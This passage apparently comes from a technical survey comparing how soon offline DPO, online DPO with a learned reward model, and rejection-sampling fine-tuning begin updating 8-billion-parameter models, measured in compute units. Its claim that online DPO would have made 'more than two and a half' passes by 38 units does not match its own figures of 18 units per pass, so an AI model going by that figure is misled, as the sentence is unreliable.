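None of the five studies includes offline DPO or a learned reward model, so none plots all three families against the same compute axis. The worked example with 8-billion-parameter models shows where the curves would start. Offline DPO on existing pairs starts learning immediately and finishes its first pass after 8 forward units. Online DPO needs 6 units to train a reward model before its first update, and finishes its first pass after 18. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning with 16 answers per prompt needs 38 units before its first update if it samples for all the prompts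 in advance. By then, offline DPO could have made six passes and online DPO more than two and a half. Filtering can start earlier if the team samples and trains on a few thousand prompts at a time, as RAFT does.
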